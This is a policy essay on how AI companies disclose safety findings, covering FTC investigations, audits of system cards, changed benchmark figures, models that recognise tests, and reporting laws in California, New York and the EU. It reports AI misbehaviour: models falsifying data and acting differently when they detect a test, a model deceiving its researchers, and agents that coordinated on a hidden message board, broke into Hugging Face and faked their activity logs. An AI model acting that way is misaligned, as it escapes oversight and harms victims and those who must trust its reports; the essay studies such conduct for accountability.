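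Penalties like these can undo the pressure to publish even when everyone knows that a company tested. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers who could prove what they know still reveal only part of it. In the danger example, suppose that publishing any result above 0 brings lawsuits and inspections that hurt the company as much as 30 extra points of danger would. A company that found 50 would then be as badly off as if people rated it 80. If it stays quiet, along with the companies that found 100, people will assume 75, so it does better by staying quiet. The companies that found 100 benefit most, because people assume 75 for them too.

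### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC's inquiry is the obvious case to check for signs that companies are penalised for being candid about dangers. The agency confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent the two companies civil investigative demands, which compel a company to hand over evidence before any lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies, which it did not name, had received similar demands.

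Walker reports that the FTC's inquiry was already under way when OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach, the best-known disclosure, on 21 July. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the inquiry to the summer. Earlier disclosures might have prompted it, but no official has said so.

The companies' reports may well have influenced what the FTC asked for in October. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) notes that the companies had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions and hacking websites, and the demands cover incidents of this kind. But the FTC also had the Axios investigation and complaints from others. Curi, whose source described the demands, does not report that they cite any system card or incident report. The evidence is therefore consistent with the FTC having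 used the companies' candour against them, but does not prove it.

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices, and a company's openness affects the two kinds of case differently. To prove deception, the agency would compare what a company told customers with what it knew, which may be why it asked for marketing materials as well as incident records. A company that published its bad results is in a better position in such a case than one that advertised safety and withheld them. An unfairness case concerns the harm itself, and a company's own description of an incident could be the best evidence against it.

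The FTC's inquiry may also extend to outside testers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays a CBS report that the agency planned to request information from METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report. Companies might show such groups less if they expect investigators to obtain the groups' notes.

### Whether to protect companies that report

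Some proposals for a duty to report include a safe harbour, a promise that the authorities will not use certain reports against the company that made them. The example shows how this could help even without removing the whole penalty for publishing. If the promise reduced the penalty from 30 points to 20, a company that found 50 would be at 70 after publishing, which is better than the 75 that silence implies. It would therefore publish, and only the companies with a result of 100 would stay silent.

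Companies also have reason to doubt that officials will treat a report as help. In October a White House task force on AI ordered companies to give immediate notice of incidents. Ferguson, who co-chairs the task force, also heads the agency that is investigating two of the companies. The courts offer uncertain protection. Nolan reports that in August a district court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of its models, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label.

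The main argument against legal protection for companies that report incidents is that the threat of lawsuits and fines gives them a reason to prevent incidents. If a report brought immunity for the incident itself, a careless company could file one after every accident, and the people it harmed would have no claim. Customers and outside researchers would learn nothing from confidential reports. Companies also already gain from publicising some dangers, so the public would give up legal rights in exchange for some reports it would have received anyway.

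These are good objections to immunity for the harm, but they are weaker against a narrower rule. A law could stop regulators and plaintiffs from using a prompt, accurate report as evidence, but let them prove the same facts from other records. Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in. The protection would matter most for misbehaviour and failed safeguards, which companies have the least commercial reason to reveal. It should not cover false statements, because readers would have little reason to believe a report if false statements in it carried no penalty.

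Even this rule would make some valid claims harder to prove, and companies would argue over which records counted as part of a report. These drawbacks are probably worth accepting for incidents that nobody else would have discovered. They are harder to justify when the victim already knows who was responsible, because the authorities would soon have learned most of what was in the report anyway.

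## Outside checks on published safety reports

Readers of a safety report usually can't tell which tests the company ran but didn't report, or how good the published ones were. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure this problem, mostly by checking company documents against a list of what readers need to know.

### What the reports leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard that McCaslin helped write. Under the standard, a report should state, for example, how many questions a test had, which version of the model took it, what the testers did to draw out the model's full ability, and how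 well human experts did. For most tests, two of the researchers scored independently before all three settled any disagreements, and the companies could comment on the results.

Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. Reporting on individual tests was less complete. Counting partial credit, Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23 criteria and Google's met 5 of 19. No company published a sample question, gave full details of its elicitation or stated concretely what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong.

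Some of the omissions could have misled a careful reader. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The first version had apparently become too easy to show the improvement. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which SecureBio published after OpenAI's report, but OpenAI could have warned readers about the limits of the easier format.

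Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. This comparison is much more worrying than the steady progress in Google's chart.

These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so most others would probably have scored lower. The comparison also left out uplift trials and expert red-teaming, so it can't show how strong a company's whole case was. Anthropic, for instance, based its decision about Claude Opus 4 mainly on its uplift trial.

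Safety frameworks are even vaguer. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them in December 2025, Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria came from industries with decades of practice, so low scores were to be expected. But a company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company broke its policy.

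Companies also rewrite these policies, often without saying what they changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would not learn of 64% of the significant changes. That figure includes changes where the company mentioned the general subject but not what it did to the commitment, and excluding them lowers it to 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

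Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision of its policy since version 2.2, while xAI revised its framework four times without describing the changes. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced with different text under the same web address or version label.

A language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and no other person coded independently of Zhu, who designed the study. This is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages, particularly because Anthropic's policies are part of the sample. But Zhu released the documents and the coding, so anyone who doubts a judgement can compare the two versions. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every changed commitment, which would be a very small burden on them.

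Other ratings cover more subjects in less depth. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also covers matters such as training data and environmental impact, so it only partly measures safety reporting. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the average score was 40 out of 100. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history.

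A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. For risk assessment, which covers dangerous capability tests and outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed that category.

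The grades deserve limited confidence because each expert could weight the indicators freely and the institute had to assume that official reports were truthful. One indicator also records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a political position rather than a measure of how well the company tests its models.

The facts collected for the panel are more useful. No company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the index examined, and almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic had run uplift trials on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on its successor, Opus 4.7. Google could cite a randomised laboratory trial with novices, but the trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

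### Missing and late reports

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and the detailed report that Reed and colleagues examined is dated 27 June. Both explanations have some merit, since a minor model may not need a full set of new tests and an experimental one may still change. But the company alone decides which models are minor or experimental, and people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro before the detailed report came out.

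xAI went further that July and released its flagship model without any system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* relays a reply from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who called it "false" that the company had run no dangerous capability tests. He may well have been right, but outsiders can learn nothing from an unpublished test. xAI published a safety policy in August, and Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reports that the company soon violated it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1.

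xAI's reporting improved in 2026, though unevenly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. After SpaceX acquired the company, it launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July without a card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated five days later.

SpaceXAI says the card's main purpose is to detail the model's capabilities, to show where it is most useful. The chapter on biology and chemistry calls the model's knowledge "sub-threshold" but gives no threshold. It reports a score of 65.5% on the virology test but does not say whether the model had to pick one answer or all the correct ones, the same detail that had hidden o3's improvement.

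Some companies also report potentially dangerous abilities as product features. SpaceXAI devotes a chapter to how well Grok 4.5 can help develop new AI models, an ability that OpenAI and Anthropic treat as a possible danger. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test that uses flaws in real software. Z.ai did not assess the risk. Outsiders can still use such figures, but they can't tell from them whether the company considered what safeguards the ability calls for.

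The Future of Life Institute found even less from other developers. It looked for tests in five areas (weapons, cyberattacks, automated research, misalignment and manipulation) and found none for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or the French model Mistral Large 3. The institute suggests that Chinese developers make fewer public commitments partly because they answer to state regulators, who require their own assessments and filings. But it found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers the most severe dangers.

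Meta's reporting improved the most, and the company rose from sixth place in the institute's previous index to fourth. In a long report on its Muse Spark model, Meta said it could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack. It therefore added safeguards and rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". Meta did not report any tests of manipulation, while Google did but, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, referred readers to its report on the previous model for many of the details.

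### The changed figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a report for Fortune, Forlini (2026) traced the changes through archived copies of the page. OpenAI said that it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reason was unrelated to the figures.

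| Result | First version | Late afternoon | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| False statements, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Advanced mathematics, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Advanced mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact copy of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of how the available model performs. This explanation fits the change in Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9% well, but it is less convincing for the rate of false statements. That change was only 2.2 points, but it halved the rate, and OpenAI then restored the original figure. The mathematics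 score of a competitor's model fell by nearly ten points, which is more than the ordinary variation OpenAI described.

Not every change favoured Astra. Two Anthropic models gained one to two points on a healthcare test, and an increase in Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's lead over it look smaller. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, but that companies should report what changed.

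Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical, saying that a company can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions to get scores that suit its marketing better, and that the system card gave "barely any details" about the test of false statements, not even the number of items. OpenAI does disclose that its scores are the maximum at any effort setting. Choosing the maximum can raise the reported score even if nobody cheats. If a model's true score is 80 and separate runs typically vary by two points, the best of five runs will average about 82.3.

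Whether a company should publish its best run depends on the test's purpose. On a general benchmark, such as mathematics, the best run makes the product look better than it usually is. On a dangerous capability test, the best run is the right one to use, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. On a test of safeguards, the worst run matters most.

Most of the altered figures came from general benchmarks. Only the ExploitBench figure measured a dangerous ability, and it concerned the older model. The changes therefore give little reason to doubt OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical, though they are a good reason to ask for a public record of corrections. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has such a record. Five days after publishing the card, the company listed corrections to several results, including its hacking and self-harm tests. The list names the tests but omits the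 old scores, so readers can't tell how much the figures changed.

### How much a clean result proves

Leaving out the number of test items matters most when a company reports that its model never, or hardly ever, failed. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of behaving well in all of 100 trials. So 100 clean trials can't rule out a true failure rate of nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

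For larger tests, the highest plausible rate is about three divided by the number of clean trials, which gives 0.3% for 1,000 trials and 0.03% for 10,000. Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview seemed to hide forbidden actions in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Testers would need about 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of catching even one case at that rate, which is why companies also monitor real use.

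SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of harmful requests when attacked with jailbreaks, but the report's section on the test doesn't give the number of requests. If the model complied with one request out of 137, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.4%. If it complied with 73 out of 10,000, the highest plausible rate would be about 0.9%.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester may learn little more from a hundred rewordings of ten requests than from the ten requests alone.

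### Models that recognise a test

A larger sample doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, concluded that models now do this and that reliable testing before release has become harder.

The possible error in a measured rate depends on how often the model recognises a test. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, and its reasoning mentioned a possible test in at least 41% of samples. If that share applies to this task and Astra never falsifies data when it suspects a test, all the falsification comes from the other 59% of runs, and the rate in ordinary use would be 0.17 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.29%. That is still low, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. If Astra had recognised 95% of the runs as tests,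 the same result would imply a rate of 3.4%.

Nobody knows the true share, and the assumption of perfect behaviour may be wrong too. A model might even behave worse in a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as Astra may have done in UK AISI's simulations.

If a model detects that it is being tested, this mainly weakens reassuring results, such as a perfect record of good behaviour. A working exploit still proves that the model can produce one, even if it detected the test.

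Testers can make their tests more realistic or replay real tasks, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding work. They can also alter the model's internal signals so that it is less likely to treat the situation as a test, and see whether its behaviour changes. The Future of Life Institute lists a check of this kind among Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7. Outside testers can run such a check only if the company gives them access to the model's internals.

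### What outside testers can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. This is enough to find jailbreaks and, if the company removes the safeguards, to get an idea of what the model can do. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to different words. With white-box access, testers can study all of the model's internal activity and retrain it to reveal abilities it would otherwise not show.

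Deeper access mainly reduces the risk of missing a danger, but it also makes it easier for someone to steal the model or leak how the company built it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these security risks with technical controls and confidentiality agreements, and point out that other industries already do so.

Testers also need information and time. Without details of the company's tests, they may repeat its mistakes. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A year later, Apollo got three days for GPT-6 Astra, although that model was far more capable. A few days may be enough to run existing tests, but testers need longer to design new ones, investigate a strange result and rerun the test.

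Outside testing can also come too late to inform some decisions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished some of their tests only after a period of broad internal use. Those tests could still inform the public release, but not the decision to let staff use the model. OpenAI was the only company that disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so others may do no better.

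Independent testing is the best way to find out what a particular model does, as UK AISI's work on Astra showed. But it can't reveal whether the company left out unfavourable results, followed its own policy or overruled its safety staff.

### Standards, audits and who pays

Reporting standards are meant to limit selective publication. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that companies disclose whether they ran a test on earlier versions of a model without reporting the result, and when each audience received the results. It also suggests registering plans for secret tests in advance and publishing a cryptographic hash of each plan, so that outsiders could later check that the company had not dropped a test because it disliked the result. Such a standard takes little effort to follow and makes gaps easier to see, but it can't verify that the companies' answers are true.

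Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most important safety claims are often the hardest for others to reproduce. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require researchers to release their evidence or, if it is too dangerous to publish, show it to approved reviewers. Researchers who can do neither could not use that evidence to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. The rule would have little direct effect on system cards, because companies publish those themselves. But companies could voluntarily apply the same principle by presenting their judgements as opinions, not findings, when nobody can check them.

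An audit goes further than a standard, because the auditor looks at internal records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and the way it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance:

- *Level 1* matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
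- *Level 2* gives auditors more confidential information and covers risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- *Levels 3 and 4* are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

A good audit could establish whether a published score matches the original records, how many runs the company discarded and whether it overruled its safety staff. An auditor could have determined which of the Astra figures was right. But a company can keep accurate records of a poor test, so auditors would also need the freedom to choose their own measures, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and enough expertise to know which ones matter.

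Several of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, which could gain work from it. That is no reason to reject the proposal, since they also know what testers lack.

Evaluators paid by the company they evaluate have the same conflict of interest. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay outside testers, which it saw as limiting the testers' independence. Testing takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, so somebody has to fund it. But a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften bad news, because the company can hire someone else next time.

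Government bodies depend on politicians rather than on the companies' money. UK AISI published unwelcome results about Astra, but officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Charities can also pay for independent work, but they would probably struggle to fund deep audits of every leading developer.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving to or from an AI company. They also call for a public body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, AI companies could pay into a common fund that an independent body would use to hire auditors. The companies would still pay for the audits, but they could no longer choose the auditor or threaten to end the contract.

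An auditor's right to publish its findings matters at least as much as who pays for the audit. Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but if a company can keep the findings secret, the public will still have to rely on the company's own account.

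## Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

OpenAI's staff concluded on 6 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical. No reporting law for advanced AI required the company to tell anyone that week. California and the European Union (EU) already had such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, but these laws apply mainly when a company releases a model or after something has gone wrong.

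The laws contain three duties that people often confuse:

- *Publishing a safety framework.* This is the company's general policy, and it need not mention any particular model.
- *Reporting test results.* The company reports what it found when it tested one model, usually at release.
- *Reporting an incident.* The company tells the authorities about something that has happened, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

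| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed |
| Test results | Summary published at release | Published at release | Full report to the AI Office at release, with a public summary where needed |
| Incidents | To the state emergency office within 15 days | To a new state office within 72 hours | To the AI Office and national authorities within 2 to 15 days |
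| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million the previous year. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the full text.

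These large developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

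SB 53's list does not include helping a human hacker, so the danger that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview falls mostly outside the law unless the model carries out the attack largely on its own.

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Deployment includes giving the model to a single outside organisation for its own use, but not giving access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. This definition is clearer than the word "public" in Anthropic's policy, which led outsiders to argue over whether Project Glasswing counted as public deployment.

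The law doesn't specify which tests a company must run or how well. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in an analysis that the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks.

A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It sends these summaries, which are not public, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses.

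Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. The company must report an incident to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

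SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers voluntary statements, so it applied to OpenAI's 7 August announcement of its doubts about Astra, which the company was not required to make.

California's whistleblower rules protect staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These staff can report evidence of a specific and substantial danger, or of a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would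 have dismissed the employee anyway. The rules don't protect someone who goes to a newspaper, and employees who aren't responsible for these risks have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as close to California's law in many respects.

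New York's amended RAISE Act defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version has no third-party audits or whistleblower protections, so older descriptions of the act that mention compulsory audits are out of date. As in California, incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to IRMI, an insurance research publisher.

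The best-known difference between New York's law and California's is New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, but it may be less strict than it looks. Under Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that discovered a problem on 1 March but took until 20 March to decide that it qualified would have until 23 March to report it to New York. If California's 15 days ran from the discovery, the report there would have been due on 16 March.

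New York's more important advantage may be its new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that this office can make rules. So it could fix some of the vague wording without another law.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will, so officials can learn about a model before it is finished. But computing power triggers the notice, so a company could send it before running any tests for dangerous abilities.

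The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that pose systemic risks, reduce those risks, protect the models' weights and report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

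Under the code, the AI Office receives the full framework and a full report on each model, usually by the time the model goes on the EU market. The deadline for a first report on an incident depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, basic rights, property or the environment

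The code gives more guidance than SB 53 on what a framework must contain. METR (2025) based a template framework mainly on the code. The template includes sections on how a company decides which risks to accept and when it expects its models to reach higher levels of danger.

The Act contains few rules for models that a company doesn't release. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, also excludes purely internal use that isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights.

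Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and the EU's general whistleblower law has covered people who report breaches of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring, but not these duties.

### Before any harm

None of the three laws requires a company to report promptly that an unreleased model has shown a dangerous ability. California's law comes closest because its summaries on internal use may reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt, but they leave out detail and can arrive months after the finding. The rule on deceptive models can also apply before any harm, but it covers what a model has done to its developer, not what it could help an attacker do.

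None of the laws requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. California's Attorney General can seek a fine under SB 53 after a violation, but the act provides no power to block a model. New York removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases when it amended the RAISE Act.

Only the EU gives a regulator direct power over a model's availability. The Commission can ask a company for documents, test the model itself and, if necessary, request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine. The Commission will often receive the full report only on release day, so it is more likely to act once people are using the model, though it could act at launch if it already had serious concerns.

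### What OpenAI owed for the two Astra models

OpenAI is large enough to be subject to all the duties above, and both models presumably exceeded the computing thresholds. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, so OpenAI had no duties under it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with both SB 53 and the EU code. The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU.

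| 2026 | Due in California | Due in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August: GPT-6 Astra may be Critical | Nothing at once; possibly a confidential summary by early November | Nothing new |
| 3 September: GPT-6 Astra released | Public transparency report the same day | Full report to the AI Office the same day, or by 24 September with an interim report |
| 28 September: GPT-6.1 Astra dropped | Possibly a confidential summary by late December | Probably nothing |

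The finding of 6 August was not a critical safety incident under California law, because it concerned what Astra could do and nobody had been harmed. OpenAI may have had to include it in its next summary on internal use. If the company files every three months and the finding came at a random point in that cycle, there was about a 30% chance (28 days out of 92) that a filing fell due before the release. If none did, the state would have learned of the finding from OpenAI's public announcement before the law required the company to report it.

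OpenAI could also argue that the finding did not belong in the summary. Its framework applies to models it has released and "in some cases" to models in internal use, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A test of how well Astra attacks browsers is not clearly about that risk. I expect a cautious company would report the finding anyway, since a model that can break into hardened systems is more dangerous if it escapes control, but the wording leaves it unclear whether the company must.

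OpenAI had to publish a transparency report on 3 September, and the system card could serve as one. If Astra went on the EU market the same day, OpenAI also had to send the AI Office a full report that day. The code lets a company that acts in good faith and sends an interim report immediately delay the full report by up to 15 business days, in this case until 24 September.

GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers, so OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report. The reports that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers could matter under SB 53. However, the law excludes deception in tests designed to catch it, and the two evaluations that OpenAI cited were apparently of this kind. The exclusion is sensible because a company would otherwise have to file a report each time such a test detected deception. If the model also deceived staff during ordinary work, and this showed a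 materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to tell the emergency office. For anything it had discovered by 28 September, the deadline was 13 October at the latest.

The public therefore had no legal right to the scores that would show how badly GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. A company that cancels a dangerous model instead of releasing it with safeguards avoids most of its duty to explain what it found.

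### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53's incident rule. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their own activity logs. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

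No one was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could have applied. Mission Local describes that rule as covering behaviour outside an evaluation, but the statute excludes only behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The break-in began during an evaluation that OpenAI had designed to measure how well models write exploits. Faking logs looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The state could still reasonably conclude that the incident did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, but experts would disagree on that judgement, and the hearing left it largely unexplained.

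State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right. Still, SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, whereas after the break-in OpenAI decided what investigators could examine. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

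An incident deadline also does little if the company doesn't notice the incident, because SB 53 counts the 15 days from discovery. Poor monitoring therefore postpones the duty to report. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework

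SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, so failing to do so can break the law. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent accusation of this in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported its claim that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity without adding the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report.

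OpenAI may have intended this reading from the start. But a company that can interpret an unclear rule in the document that announces a release will rarely be caught breaking that rule.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a September complaint in which the Midas Project alleged at least three violations. The new Frontier Governance Framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.

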